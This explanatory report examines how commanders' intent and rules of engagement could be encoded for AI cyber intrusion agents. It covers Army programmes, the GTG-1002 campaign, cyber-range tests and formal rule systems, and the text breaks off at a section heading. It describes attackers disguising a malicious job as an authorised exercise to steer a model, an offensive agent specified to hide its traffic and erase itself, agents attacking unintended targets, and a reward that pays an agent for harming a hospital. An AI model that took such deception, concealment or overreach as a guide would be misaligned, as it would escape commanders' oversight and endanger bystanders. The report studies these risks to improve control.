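# Translating commander's intent and rules of engagement into objectives for AI intrusion agents

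## What do commander's intent, rules of engagement and intrusion agents mean?

Armed forces run operations in computer networks, some to copy information from an adversary's systems and others to change how those systems work. The operators follow orders in which a commander sets out the purpose of the operation, what has to happen and what is off limits. An intrusion agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out steps inside other people's networks to reach a set goal. When such an agent takes over part of a human operator's work, somebody has to turn the order into a tasking that the agent can act on. The tasking consists of the agent's goal, its limits, data about the target, its permissions and its duties to report.

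Officers have always written orders for other people, and they can leave out whatever they expect those people to know already. Most of the difficulty in tasking an agent starts with this reliance on assumed knowledge.

### How an order reaches an operator

An order changes as it passes down the chain of command, because several people interpret it before it reaches the person at the keyboard. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes the end state as a political-strategic statement of the conditions for an acceptable conclusion. Each commander below that level works out what the higher commander's intent means for their own part of the operation, then issues guidance to the next level down. A plan becomes an operation order when it takes effect, at a set time or on a signal.

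The U.S. Army's 2019 manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0) defines commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and the desired military end state. It should let subordinates achieve the commander's results "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". The intent may also list key tasks, which are the significant things the force as a whole must do, along with the purpose of each. The Army wants the intent to be a brief paragraph in the order and to give a broader purpose than the "why" in the unit's own mission statement, so that subordinates can see the operation's purpose at two levels of command above their own.

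NATO sets minimum content for the intent but no format. The commander must state the purpose of the main activities, whether they run at the same time or in sequence, which risks the commander will and will not accept, and how all of this supports the higher objectives. In the part on risk, the commander can tell subordinates how much may go wrong in pursuit of the aim.

Below the intent come the tasks that a particular unit must carry out, and then the limits. US planning doctrine divides limits into constraints, which are requirements from higher command to take an action, such as "report every hour", and restraints, which prohibit an action, such as "do not touch the hospital's systems". According to NATO, such limits can come from international law, treaties, the mandate of the operation, political or military authorities, or caveats, which are conditions that troop-contributing nations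 attach to the use of their own forces. The broader US term "operational limitation", as the online dictionary Multitran reproduces it from the joint planning manual, covers constraints, restraints and other restrictions, including diplomatic agreements and rules of engagement.

These terms can confuse engineers, who use "constraint" for any limit that a system may not cross, including much of what a military planner calls a restraint. The engineers' sense is more convenient for discussing agents, but the military distinction still matters because an agent can break a duty by doing nothing. Software that blocks forbidden actions won't detect, for example, that an agent failed to send a required report.

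Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from higher authority on the use of force. NATO defines them as setting the circumstances, conditions, degree and manner in which forces may apply force "or actions which might be construed as provocative". The narrower US joint definition covers the circumstances and limitations under which forces start or continue combat engagement with other forces they encounter. A quiet entry into a logistics server is hard to see as combat engagement, but the server's owner could easily construe it as provocative, so the NATO wording fits network operations better. ROE may be stricter than the law, so an operator can have a lawful target but no permission to act on it. NATO planners also send provisional requests for rules up the chain of command while they are still analysing the mission, but this works only for needs that somebody has foreseen.

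At this stage, a legal adviser on the staff checks the plan and the proposed rules against the law of armed conflict, which governs how parties to a war may fight. The commander considers this advice before deciding. The operator usually receives the resulting decision, such as a cleared target with a condition attached, but the reasoning behind the condition tends to stay at headquarters.

### The logistics order

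An invented order shows how the parts fit together. *Our force will withdraw across the river tonight. The enemy brigade on the far side must be unable to organise its resupply fast enough to interfere. By 08:00 our force is to be across, and the enemy's logistics network is to be working as it did before. Between 02:00 and 08:00, reduce the message capacity of the brigade's logistics server by half. Act on that server only. A civilian hospital uses the same hosting provider, and its services must not suffer. Report when the reduction begins and when it ends.*

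The first three sentences are the intent. They give the purpose (a safe withdrawal), the obstacle to it and the end state, including the condition of the enemy's own network afterwards. The fourth sentence is the task. The rest are limits. Two are restraints, on other systems and on the hospital, and one, the duty to report, is a constraint in the doctrinal sense. "Act on that server only" also sets most of the authorised scope, meaning the systems, actions and period that the tasking permits.

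Some phrases in the order both define the task and limit it. "By half" sets a target, but most human readers would also take it as a ceiling, because a commander who wanted the server disabled completely would have asked for that. "Between 02:00 and 08:00" also does both. The order doesn't label either phrase as a limit, but an operator who has read a few hundred such orders would recognize both as limits.

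### Mission command

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. NATO sums it up as centralised intent and decentralised execution. The U.S. Army traces it to the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers had noticed that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster if they had the authority to decide. The resulting method, *Auftragstaktik* ("mission-type tactics"), entered the German drill regulations in 1888. A commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, resources and a time frame, and the subordinate made the plan. Leaders had to adapt to the situation as they personally saw it, even if that meant violating earlier guidance or directives.

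The Army's showcase example of mission command is a letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push as far as he could into the enemy's interior. He declined "to lay down for you a plan of campaign", though he asked to see Sherman's plan. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman restated the aim in his own words and inferred from it that he must keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Mission command constantly requires subordinates to make such inferences from their commander's purpose.

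The reliability of such inferences depends on more than written orders. The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A commander can write down and hand over only the intent and the mission orders. The others are qualities of people and of the relations between them. According to the Army, trust comes from shared experience and from a common background, education and professional language. Shared understanding starts with doctrine and military schooling, takes time to establish and is lost if it isn't maintained. A hastily assembled unit can work because its members, who may never have met, went through the same training.

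In an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis, Virginia, published before the 2019 manual, General Stephen Townsend conceded that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere" and that practice could differ considerably from theory. People also misread intent, and some subordinates have learned that initiative gets them into trouble. AI agents should be compared with these real subordinates, not ideal ones.

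Under mission command, subordinates' freedom varies with the situation. The U.S. Army tells commanders to set the level of control by considering factors that include the ROE, the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity, and the levels of training, trust and shared understanding. Operations that must integrate effects within a limited time may call for more central control. By those criteria, the logistics order would call for tight control even of an experienced human operator, because it has a fixed six-hour window and a hospital next door. But the Army adds that subordinates in a tightly controlled operation must still use initiative when the existing orders no longer make sense. Commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do with the authority delegated to them.

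### How an intrusion agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. To make it an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software and give it tools, which are programs the model can call, for instance to read a file or run a command. The operator supplies a goal, instructions and a description of the tools. The model then produces a "tool call", which is text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far, and the model takes in this longer text and produces the next tool call. This loop repeats until the model produces text saying the goal has been reached or the software stops it.

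The loop is older than language models. *REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated agent for defending networks that monitors a system, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge throughout. Each step has its own component, whereas in a language-model agent one model does most of the analysing and planning by writing text.

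*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, traces an agent's choices to two kinds of training. Pretraining on internet-scale text gives the model broad knowledge of the world. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives feedback on the results, lets agents develop strategies for reaching goals. What the model learns from both is stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, which people find very hard to interpret, rather than in a list of instructions that a person could look up.

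The author of malware with fixed logic decides beforehand what it will check for and what it will do in each case. In a situation the author did not foresee, the malware does nothing or does the wrong thing, but a reviewer who has the code can in principle go through the cases before launch. The systems that competed in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fall between fixed-logic malware and language-model agents. They found, exploited and patched software flaws without human help, but according to Dotterrer and colleagues, they handled only predefined types of program and flaw, and their methods did not carry over to varied software or unpredictable conditions. A language-model agent can attempt a situation that nobody listed, which makes it attractive to militaries but also means that nobody can review its behaviour case by case in advance.

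A soldier recognizes an order by its source, but a language model receives the order, tool results and any text it encounters in the target network as one continuous stream. Dotterrer and colleagues note that the model has no principled way to distinguish commands it should carry out from text it should only process. When an agent is working inside an adversary's systems, the adversary controls much of that stream.

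### What the order leaves out

Every order is incomplete because, as the U.S. Army puts it, "No plan can account for every possibility." The problem is worse in network operations. Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cyber C2*, a study of command and control by Australian defence scientists, that cyberspace is largely inscrutable to commanders because it combines extreme variety, high malleability and extreme velocity. Its parts depend on one another in more ways than anyone can track, small changes can have dramatic consequences, and everything moves fast. An operation also changes the environment it takes place in, since degrading an information system degrades part of cyberspace.

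The logistics order has gaps of this kind. It does not say whether to continue if the force is across the river by 05:00, when the purpose has been served but the task has three hours left to run. It does not say whether "that server" still applies if the brigade's technicians switch to a standby machine at the same provider. It also does not say whether "half" refers to the server's peak capacity or to the traffic on a quiet night, and the difference could decide whether the enemy notices anything. A human operator would settle some of these points without noticing them and call to ask about the others, relying on background knowledge: years in the same service, the last briefing, and a fair idea of how the commander would react to a hospital losing its patient records.

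An agent meets the same gaps and fills them from its training. If a model was trained on a large part of the internet, its training data probably covered more about hospitals, hosting providers and military doctrine than any single operator knows, and it may well make the sensible guess. The harder problem is that the commander cannot tell beforehand which guess it will make. Officers can predict one another because they know what the others were taught, but they have no such basis for predicting a model. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that operators who cannot explain an agent's actions also lack the understanding to predict its future ones. Orders rarely spell out how to weigh an outcome against the risk that the adversary identifies the attacker, or when a tool is worth exposing, and Dotterrer and colleagues list both among the judgments that no current benchmark attempts to measure.

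Military experience suggests that a longer order is a poor remedy, at least for human readers. The U.S. Army's field regulations of 1905 warned against detailed instructions where the situation might change before the order arrived, or where its author could not fully forecast the circumstances. They advised stressing the object and leaving the means open. But that advice depends on the reader having the right background. Dotterrer and colleagues also point out that ROE, operational authorities and oversight requirements were all developed on the assumption that a human would apply them.

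Explicit rules can supply some of the missing judgment. Panigrahi and colleagues sort their defensive agent's actions into those it may take alone, those that need a human's confirmation and those it must never take. They accept that choosing a counter-action depends on too many factors to set out clearly, even for human defenders, but they still want administrators to state what is not allowed. This division seems reasonable, because prohibitions are easier to write down than judgments. However, their agent protects systems that its administrators run and can inspect. An intrusion agent has to apply its prohibitions in a network that neither it nor its commander has seen, and it may not know, for example, which machine belongs to a hospital.

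## Are armed forces already giving AI agents offensive cyber tasks?

The US Army already uses AI agents for cyber work. The uses it has described in any detail are on its own networks, with people checking the results. It has also picked a company's bid for an agent meant mainly for attack, but neither its public statements nor press reports on the two efforts describe an agent carrying out an offensive mission. The best-documented case of an agent breaking into other people's networks is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025.

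### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which leads the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. ARCYBER's commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a panel that the group has about ten people who develop AI agents, build the software around them and train them, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

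Each agent gets a work role from the human cyber force. The first roles included data engineer and exploitation analyst. In US practice, an exploitation analyst looks for ways into a target's systems. By October the task force had "mapped out" a complete defensive team of agents, known as a Cyber Protection Team, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), an article on the trade site DefenseScoop.

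TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* reports that an agent needs the command's Job Qualification Readiness approval before it gets a mission, and that the standards are comparable to those for people. The agent works first in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and later on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. When it makes an error, staff correct its approach, retrain it and return it to its duties. Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, writes that a governance board inside ARCYBER decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised.

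In October 2026 Eubank told the Association of the United States Army's conference in Washington that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* quotes him as saying that every machine team checks in daily with its human team, which checks its work. That is looser than what the phrase often means, which is that a human approves each action before the machine takes it. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. At that pace a daily check would have to cover about three months of human work, so the reviewers would presumably sample it or take much of it on trust. That may be tolerable for analysis, where somebody can correct a mistake later. But the logistics order's window lasts six hours, so an agent that checked in once a day could start and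 finish its attack between check-ins.

It is harder to establish whether any of the current work is offensive. Eubank said ARCYBER uses its agents to attack networks as well as to operate, secure and defend them. But the duties he and the reporters describe, such as hunting for intruders and managing security risks, protect the Army's own systems, and the coverage contains no example of an attack. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that officials likewise said an April exercise with technology companies was meant to show how AI could secure Army networks, not how the Army might use it offensively. The participants did discuss how to lure and manipulate an adversary's AI agents, and other armed forces can prepare to do the same to American agents.

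Eubank wants to reduce the agents' guardrails gradually as they learn, and he says no agent has strayed so far. That record comes from sandboxes and a network the Army runs, where its staff can find out what an agent touched. It is weak evidence of how the same agent would behave in an enemy's network, where staff often can't check its actions.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

ARCYBER's plan for an attack agent is codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE and officially called the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool. The Intercept obtained documents that ARCYBER had circulated to potential contractors, and *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described them in October. Other details come from the public records of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, that runs the effort with ARCYBER's technology centre.

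*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses those public records to trace the programme's progress. CFIC and the technology centre presented the idea on 24 June to 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services and a US Air Force cyber squadron. Companies then submitted 65 white papers. Five companies pitched at an online event from 6 to 8 October, and on the last day the assessors chose one, which CFIC has not named. A statement of work and a contract were still to follow. The June slides scheduled delivery of a prototype for around 23 November, less than seven weeks after the selection, which looks ambitious given that the company had not yet signed a contract. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* notes that it is unknown whether the programme has produced a working tool.

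According to CFIC's project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" in contested, cloud-based and air-gapped systems. An air-gapped network has no outside connection, so an agent inside one may be unable to ask anyone for approval at runtime. In one example from the slides, the tool starts on a single laptop, searches the local network for other machines, and produces versions of itself that can run on a tablet and two kinds of desktop computer.

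The leaked documents state the purpose more openly. According to a question-and-answer sheet for vendors, offensive missions are the main focus, and "neutralizing" a target can mean anything from temporarily disabling it to deleting it. The agents should report back as little as possible, hide any transmissions they cannot avoid and erase themselves when the job is done. This would conflict with the logistics order, which requires a report when the reduction begins and another when it ends. Someone would have to decide whether reporting or staying quiet takes priority.

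People would exercise most of their judgment before launch. Operators can give the agents initial triggers that set what to attack and where, and Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* relays that these "predefined triggers" should help agents distinguish targets precisely. This report treats a trigger as a pre-encoded judgment, a decision that people make beforehand and write into the tasking. For the logistics order, a trigger could plausibly name the brigade's server and the hours from 02:00 to 08:00. The hospital is much harder to cover because the effect on its services depends on how the hosting provider shares its machines among customers, and whoever writes the trigger may not know that at launch.

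Minimal oversight does not strictly contradict Eubank's assurance about humans in the loop, which he gave a week before The Intercept published. He was talking about work "right now", and ECHOTRIBBLE was a plan with a chosen bidder. But the command has promised to loosen its guardrails gradually, and it is also asking industry for a tool that would need few people from the start. Senior officials are pushing in the same direction. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 includes a project to develop and test agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the October conference that potential fears must not keep the Army from "fully embracing the technology".

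### The warnings and the Army's silence

Three specialists who spoke to The Intercept were alarmed, for different reasons. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralize threats, because AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. Krueger's opposition to the programme is unsurprising, since he founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the incidents did happen. In 2026, agents that nobody had told to attack anything broke into the AI company Hugging Face and into Australian government computers.

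Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security firm Abundant, thinks the agent may well hit its target but worries about the route it takes. An adversary might run its operation through a hacked American water utility, and an agent following the trail could take down the utility too. People tend to write orders that specify the target but not the route. Read strictly, "Act on that server only" forbids touching any other machine, but an agent often can't reach a server without passing through others. Unless the authorised scope also covers the route, the agent must work out what the order allows.

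William Marcellino, who studies military uses of AI at the RAND Corporation, compared the agents with 19-year-old Marine corporals in the Iraqi city of Ramadi. The Marine Corps could trust those corporals with live ammunition because they knew enough about the world to sense when they shouldn't do something, and he thinks public AI technology lacks that knowledge. His comparison works better as a point about predictability than about knowledge, because officers can judge where a corporal will balk from having trained and watched him, while a model's commander has no such basis for guessing.

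ARCYBER did not respond to Biddle's questions, including one about how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage. Safeguards may still exist, since the Army may have reasons to keep those of an offensive tool secret. It has disclosed more about Project Griffin, a separate programme for agents that detect and respond to attacks on its own networks. Lawrence, a DefenseScoop reporter, found two safeguards in the programme's published requirements: a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions within seconds, and an "undo" function that reverses certain commands. Both require a connection to the agent and control of the systems it has changed, neither of which ECHOTRIBBLE's operators could count on in an air-gapped enemy network.

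### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic detected a cyber campaign in September 2025, attributed it to the Chinese state, and named the group behind it GTG-1002. The group misused Claude, Anthropic's language model. Dotterrer and colleagues treat the case as the first documented autonomous cyber attack. They report that the model directed freely available security-testing tools almost independently and compromised several networks at once, despite flaws in its reasoning and methods.

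State sponsorship does not imply a military chain of command, and the case does not show whether an officer wrote anything resembling an order. The operation also collected intelligence rather than causing a cyber effect, so it offers little evidence of how an agent would handle an effect with a limit such as "by half". It does show that an attacker does not need a purpose-built military system. GTG-1002 used a commercial model and public tools more than a year before ECHOTRIBBLE's prototype was due.

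### What agents can now do

Agents have improved a good deal since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported that two OpenAI models beat Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

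The models had to gain administrator control over the Windows systems of a fictional company's research division. They started with network access but no login credentials, and AISI had not planted a route to that control. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

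Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection software ran on the machines, but no security team or AI defender responded to the intrusion. The network was small and had no real users, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router setup error also let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Evasion matters to a commander who needs surprise, and an earlier evaluation gives some reason to doubt that models are good enough at it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model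 scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved on other skills.

In other respects the test may understate what is possible, since AISI expects that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. Haigh expects open models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable ability during 2027. An armed force could then build an intrusion agent without asking an AI company for access.

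AISI gave the models only an objective, so they broke no rule when they took a shortcut that the faulty router made possible. A military agent with the same skill would come across similar shortcuts, some of them through a hospital's systems. Zero Energy did not test whether these models would obey an order that forbade such a shortcut.

The result makes part of Dotterrer and colleagues' 2026 paper outdated. They considered the inability to sustain coherent operations over many stages to be the most consequential weakness of offensive agents. They had good evidence at the time, since a leading OpenAI model scored zero on a benchmark of multi-stage operations and other agents stopped after a single objective or needed several attempts. The agents' success in all 23 completed runs resolves much of that concern. But Dotterrer and colleagues also wanted to see agents perform "under adversarial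 pressure" before they would call fully autonomous offence against sophisticated adversaries feasible, and no one tried to stop the agents in Zero Energy.

Their broader argument also applies to more capable agents. They describe a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to direct and govern them, which widens as agents improve. They say the gap is hard to close because operators distrust systems whose decisions they can't interpret. Organisations therefore delay using these systems, and without experience of using them, nobody can write well-calibrated rules. Adversaries adopting the same technology leave less time to solve these problems. Task Force Lexington's method, with its sandbox, daily checks and gradual release, is a sensible way to gain that experience on friendly networks. ECHOTRIBBLE's developers can copy only part of it, because an agent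 built for enemy networks gets its first real experience by breaking into one.

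## In what forms can an order be given to an AI agent?

An operator can give an agent an order as text, or specialists can translate the order into rules in a formal language that software can process. Engineers can also train the agent beforehand by scoring its behaviour, or place software between the agent and its tools to block whatever the order doesn't permit. These forms overlap, since the blocking software needs rules to apply. They differ in who translates the order, which parts of its meaning are lost in translation and what happens when the agent meets a situation the order's author did not foresee.

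### Instructions in words

Natural language needs the least translation. A staff officer can paste the logistics order unchanged into the agent's instructions, which gives the agent the purpose, the end state and the limits together. The purpose is most useful when the plan fails. If the brigade switches to a standby server, an agent that has read why the commander wants the old server's capacity halved can at least work out that doing so no longer achieves anything.

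The drawback is that the model interprets the words afresh each time it chooses an action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) discusses A2AS, a security framework that puts its policies into the text the model reads. Its developers acknowledge that the model's reasoning varies, so it may misinterpret a policy or comply with only part of it, a problem they call "security reasoning drift". An agent that respected the hospital limit in ten rehearsals could still interpret it differently during the real operation.

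Other people can also exploit this freedom. Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, recounts in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the GTG-1002 attackers presented the job to the model as an authorised defensive exercise. The owners of a target network could try something similar on a military agent. A false notice that the logistics server now belongs to the hospital might make a careful agent stop.

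### Machine-readable rules

Formal rules leave less to interpretation because they fix the terms and the logic that connects them. Salmond and colleagues, the Australian defence scientists, propose formalising command itself. Commanders would express their intent and the scope of authority in a machine-interpretable form, such as a set of goals or a task structure, and assign it to software "nodes". Each node would plan, carry out and monitor a multi-step operation, and negotiate with other nodes so that their activities didn't conflict. The scientists want each node to cover only a small part of cyberspace, because the whole is too varied for any one node to understand.

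Such an order can be imperative, listing the steps, or declarative, describing the result. An imperative version of the logistics order would list the operations to perform on the server. A declarative version would state that the server must be at half capacity from 02:00 to 08:00 and leave the method to the node. The declarative form is closer to mission command but gives a reviewer less to check before launch. Salmond and colleagues have not built a node or chosen a language for the orders. They accept that their proposal means deliberately delegating authority to machines, which they call "perhaps confronting".

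REGARD, the rule system that Panigrahi and colleagues wrote for a defensive agent, is a small working example of machine-readable ROE. It sits between the component that plans a response and the one that executes it. The if-part of each rule specifies the source of a planned action (a username or network address), its type (create, read, update or delete) and its scope, such as a folder. The then-part allows the action, allows and logs it, or denies it and substitutes a harmless response. Under one sample rule, REGARD denies any attempt to delete anything on a website and returns a "not found" error. For cases that simple matching can't handle, a rule can call a separate program.

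The rule writer is a domain expert who knows the organisation's business and security needs, and a system administrator runs the software. The planning component can't access the interface for changing rules. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO research group's workshop, raises the question of how to keep an agent's actions from affecting its ruleset, and this arrangement is one answer.

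When several rules match, the most restrictive one applies. In Panigrahi and colleagues' example, a rule against deleting anything in the users folder overrides another that allows deletions in one of its subfolders. This is cautious, but it prevents anyone from writing a general prohibition with an exception. If someone encoded the logistics order with the rule "change nothing at this hosting provider", that rule would also block the change to the brigade's server.

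Panigrahi and colleagues tested REGARD only lightly. They wrote four sample rules, two for a website and two for a network, all of them denials. They then ran the two network rules in a short program against one planned action, which REGARD blocked. But REGARD also blocks any action that no rule matches, so it would have blocked this one even with no rules loaded. They report no tests of a rule that allows an action, a conflict between rules, or a live attack.

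### Missions that staff can check before launch

REGARD evaluates one action at a time, whereas *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a whole mission. The team, from the Naval Postgraduate School and Raytheon, developed the method for uncrewed vehicles and drew on sea trials with underwater robots. A planner lays out the mission as a graph of goals. The vehicle leaves each goal by one of three paths, depending on whether it succeeds, fails beyond recovery, or detects that continuing would break a constraint. The third path matters because an impending breach often calls for a different next step from an ordinary failure. For example, the path can lead to a goal of consulting the human commander.

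In the logistics order, the goal "halve the server's capacity" could be followed by "restore it by 08:00" if the agent succeeds, "report and withdraw" if it fails, or "restore it now" if there are signs of trouble at the hospital.

The team translates this graph into an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. The ontology records which vehicles can execute each goal and which can identify each constraint. Software can then prove before launch that the vehicles are capable of the goals, that at least some courses of events might achieve them, and that no vehicle breaks a constraint in any course of events.

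The last proof is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that the vehicle will recognise a breach before it happens. Brutzman and colleagues do not include the signs of an imminent breach in the model, leaving people to describe them in text and diagrams. For the logistics order, the proof would therefore assume that the agent can tell when the hospital is about to be harmed, which is the hardest part of the task.

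### A permission in formal logic

Deontic logic is a family of logics for reasoning about permission, obligation and prohibition. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and others developed it from the 1950s, according to *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*. A version called defeasible deontic logic also handles exceptions, and *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode laws for robots. In that notation, the main permission in the logistics order could be:

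r₁: BrigadeServer, InWindow ⇒ₚ HalveCapacity

The label r₁ is the rule's name. The terms before the arrow are its conditions, and the comma between them means "and". The double arrow means the conclusion normally follows but a stronger rule can defeat it, whereas a single arrow (→) would allow no exceptions. The small p marks the conclusion as permitted, and a small o would make it obligatory. Under this rule, if the machine is the brigade's server and the time is between 02:00 and 08:00, the agent may normally halve its capacity.

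A second rule can protect the hospital:

r₂: HospitalSuffers ⇒ₒ ¬HalveCapacity

The sign ¬ means "not", so this rule obliges the agent not to halve the capacity if the hospital suffers. Adding "r₂ > r₁" gives the second rule priority when both apply. Unlike REGARD, this logic lets the person writing the rules choose which one takes priority, whether or not it is the stricter one.

The second rule applies only once the agent has established that the hospital's services are suffering. If the agent cannot observe those services, the second rule never applies and the first rule's permission stands. An author who wants the agent to stop when in doubt must instead add a condition such as HospitalUnaffected to the first rule. The English sentence "its services must not suffer" fits both versions, so whoever translates it makes a decision that the commander may not know about.

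An advantage of formal rules is that people can check them for unexpected consequences before using them. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) used a deontic logic to derive undesirable consequences from safety rules that Intel had proposed for self-driving cars.

### The cost of translation

Translation into logic has long been slow and expensive. Grosof (2024), the manager of DARPA's CODORD programme, estimated in *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)* that specialists need days to months to encode and debug one statement, at roughly $100 to $10,000. The logistics order has seven sentences and takes effect tonight, so with hand translation the staff could only fill in a template that somebody had encoded well in advance. CODORD aims to automate the translation, and DARPA's *Disruption Opportunity* page lists applying rules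 of engagement and preserving commander's intent among the possible uses.

CODORD's goal was for software to generate 80% of the logic sentences from English by the end of its second year. Intent is harder to translate into logic than a plain permission because people leave much of it unstated. DARPA's *CODORD FAQs* (2024) say that systems handling concepts such as intent will need to reason about implicit knowledge.

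*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a study from the programme, tested how well language models apply written rules on taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing. The models either answered directly or translated the rules and the facts of the case into Prolog, a logic programming language. On the hardest tax calculations, OpenAI's o3 model scored highest, at 44.4%, when it wrote Prolog without worked examples. Adding worked examples cut o3's score on those calculations to 15.2% but raised its score on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8%. A template with good examples may therefore work very well for one kind of order and badly for another.

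Many of the faulty programs ran without an error message but produced a wrong answer. For an order, this is worse than a crash because nothing alerts the staff to the mistake. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) later let models look up rules as they needed them. This raised the best scores, but weaker models often got worse at numerical tasks. Both papers test civilian rules. *DeonticBench* includes no model newer than GPT-5.2, so current models may do considerably better.

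### Closed-world and open-world rules

Every set of rules, however good the translation, needs a default for actions its author left out. The default is to forbid those actions in closed-world rules and to permit them in open-world rules.

The terms can be confusing because logicians also use "open-world" for a view about facts. In OWL, the language of Brutzman and colleagues' ontology, it means that something nobody has stated may still be true. The team found this awkward because restrictions meant to limit the modelled world sometimes made the software infer things that nobody had listed. Rules about actions can still be closed-world when they are built on an ontology that is open-world about facts.

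In an unknown network, an agent with closed-world rules does nothing to a machine that its rules don't cover. If the brigade switches to a standby server, the operation stops. The agent can't begin if its rules cover the server but not the route to it. The commander loses the effect, but nobody else is harmed.

An agent with open-world rules keeps going and may change anything that nobody thought to forbid. If the hospital keeps patient records on a storage system that the author has never heard of, the rules would allow the agent to alter it, and the staff might not find out until much later. Closed-world rules are better for cyber effects because a gap in the author's knowledge then hinders the mission instead of harming the hospital.

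Panigrahi and colleagues chose the closed default for REGARD and admit that it burdens the domain expert, who must write and maintain rules for every action the agent may need. This is tedious but possible on the expert's own network. Nobody has a list of the actions an agent will need on an enemy's network, so rule writers will be tempted to grant broad permissions such as "any machine needed to reach the server", which bring back much of the danger of open-world rules.

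Rules about classes of things can shorten the list. In AgenticRei, Joshi and colleagues' policy system, a single rule can forbid reading protected health information. That rule covers a child's cancer record because an ontology lists such records as a kind of health record. A rule could likewise protect "medical systems" without naming any. But somebody has to assign each machine to its class, and in an enemy network this will often be the agent itself, so a limit that looks fixed will depend on the model's judgment.

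### Rewards in training

A reward is a score that engineers give to an agent's behaviour during training, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely later. They set the scoring rules long before the operation, and training a model for a single six-hour mission would rarely be practical. Rewards are therefore better for teaching general habits, such as staying within scope and sending reports, than for conveying a particular order.

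If engineers turned the logistics order into a reward, they might give the agent one point for every minute that the server runs at half capacity and ten for each report. They might take away 100 points for a hospital outage or a change to another system. This reward leaves out the commander's purpose, so the agent would go on earning points after the whole force had crossed the river. It also turns the limits into penalties that other points can outweigh. Six hours at half capacity earn 360 points, so an agent that could manage this only by causing one outage would still finish 260 points ahead.

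A larger penalty would help in this case, and some training methods handle limits separately from the score. Brutzman and colleagues are wary of rewards because a reward-based system may put a mission goal ahead of ethical behaviour, especially when it has learned its rewards from data. They also think its behaviour is harder to prove correct.

The agent doesn't consult the reward during the operation. In an unforeseen situation, it acts on the habits it learned in training, which may differ from the ones the engineers wanted. An adversary can't argue against a reward as it could against a written order, but the commander can't change the reward mid-operation either.

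### Permissions enforced outside the model

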